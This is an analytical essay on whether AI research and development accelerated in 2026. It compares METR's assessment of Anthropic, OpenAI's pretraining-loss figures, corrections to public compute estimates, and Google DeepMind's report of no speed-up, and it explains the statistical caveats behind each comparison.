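Anthropic gave METR a much fuller record than outsiders normally see. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, the company's use of AI and scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that on *well-specified* tasks, those with a clearly defined goal, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

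The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how the index works, says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link this data to Epoch's public data, so values on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Range |
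|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure for its own models | 1.7 | |
| The same index with more unreleased models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

The estimate of 1.7 comes from the technical document released with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate, 1.9, is higher because it includes new models Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty interval, so including the hidden models did not change the estimated speed-up much.

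Results from internal models did help show how progress sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no change in the rate before or after. The internal results rule that out, but they are still consistent with a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data well.

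A one-time jump in capability and a lasting increase in its growth rate lead to different forecasts. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A one-time jump of 6 points followed by growth at the old rate would be level with the faster trend after about five months. After two years, the jump and subsequent growth would have added 36 points, compared with 58 under the faster trend.

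The figure of 1.4 for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's suggestions that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the index did understate the earlier models, the later speed-up could look too large or too small, depending on which models were most affected. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio even if the recent rate is right.

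Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If both companies made the same change at different times, the frontier as a whole sped up only once. This would leave METR's estimate for Anthropic intact but weaken the case that AI research assistants caused the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although it thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

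Combining companies' figures can create a speed-up that none of the companies experienced. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, which did not require either company to grow faster.

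### What the redactions leave out

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact private information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

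Redaction did not change METR's own estimate, because its researchers saw the evidence before it was redacted. But Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from them and dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities research. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have led to a clear conclusion.

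Private data can also change the apparent date of an event. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of that possibility in November.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

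OpenAI disclosed a different quantity, *pretraining loss*. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training teaches it to reason or act as an assistant. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent, and 0.80 to 45 percent.

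OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of 13 models on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a bent line to the published figures, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

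That ratio is unstable because the earlier slope is close to zero. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.004 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025. Measuring the earlier slope from GPT-4 would make the recent rate roughly 40 times as fast. The difference between the two fitted slopes, 0.134 a year, is a more stable measure of the change.

Nor does a sevenfold change in loss mean a sevenfold change in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later training that rewards successful answers and actions. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

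| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the capability index, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third in capability. An analyst tracking only loss would have missed the 2024 speed-up, and the capability index alone would not have shown which stage of training had improved.

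In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz warns that the figures may not correct for a change in how GPT-4o divides text into tokens. If a new method produces 10 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00 even when the model predicts the whole text equally well. An uncorrected change like this could have hidden progress during the flat years. The sample of code is also small, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large and sustained fall.

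gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 brought the accumulated research into use at once. If so, the steep decline is partly a catch-up and should slow down. A fall from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.80 in November 2026 averages only 0.03 a year, close to the fitted rate before the break. The loss record alone can't distinguish a catch-up from a lasting speed-up, but another year of equally rapid decline would be hard to explain as a backlog.

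### What wrong compute estimates do to a trend

According to IT之家, Anthropic's Kaplan also disclosed that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far fewer.

Such errors distort estimates of *algorithmic progress*, improvement that does not come from using more compute. Ho and colleagues estimate it by assuming:

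capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b rises as training methods improve. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This figure is very uncertain, and estimates from different model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

If outsiders always overestimated compute by a factor of three, the estimated yearly rate of improvement would still be right. But if their estimates were accurate at first and three times too high two years later, the later models would have needed only a third as much compute as analysts thought, and the true improvement would be 6 × √3, or about tenfold a year. Kaplan's correction suggests that analysts who relied on public estimates for Claude gave too much credit to compute and too little to better methods,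 but it covers only one company's models, so it does not justify replacing the sixfold figure with a tenfold one.

### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

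The two statements are compatible because one is about the rate of progress and the other is about its cause. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research effort to find as the last, and AI doubles the effort available. Progress continues at the same rate, but without AI the rate would have halved. The October report's explanation for Argon is weaker, because a high score that results from more compute still counts as faster progress. A company that treats such scores as exceptions will be slow to notice a change in trend.

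The table separates the reasons why the late-2026 figures differ.

| Figures compared | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed-up of 1.7 and METR's of 1.9 | Disclosure: METR included more unreleased models |
| 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers | Coverage: the second includes other companies |
| 1.9 for Anthropic and 7.1 for OpenAI | Measure: task performance and text prediction, at different companies |
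| Public estimates of Claude's compute and Kaplan's figures | Disclosure: outsiders lacked the training records |
| 1.9 for Anthropic and no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind | Unclear |

The companies in the last comparison use different internal indexes and made different decisions about what to publish. Anthropic may really have sped up more, especially if it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. The two indexes might also disagree about the same models. An outside evaluator could find out by giving one set of tests to both companies' released and unreleased models, going back to before October 2025.
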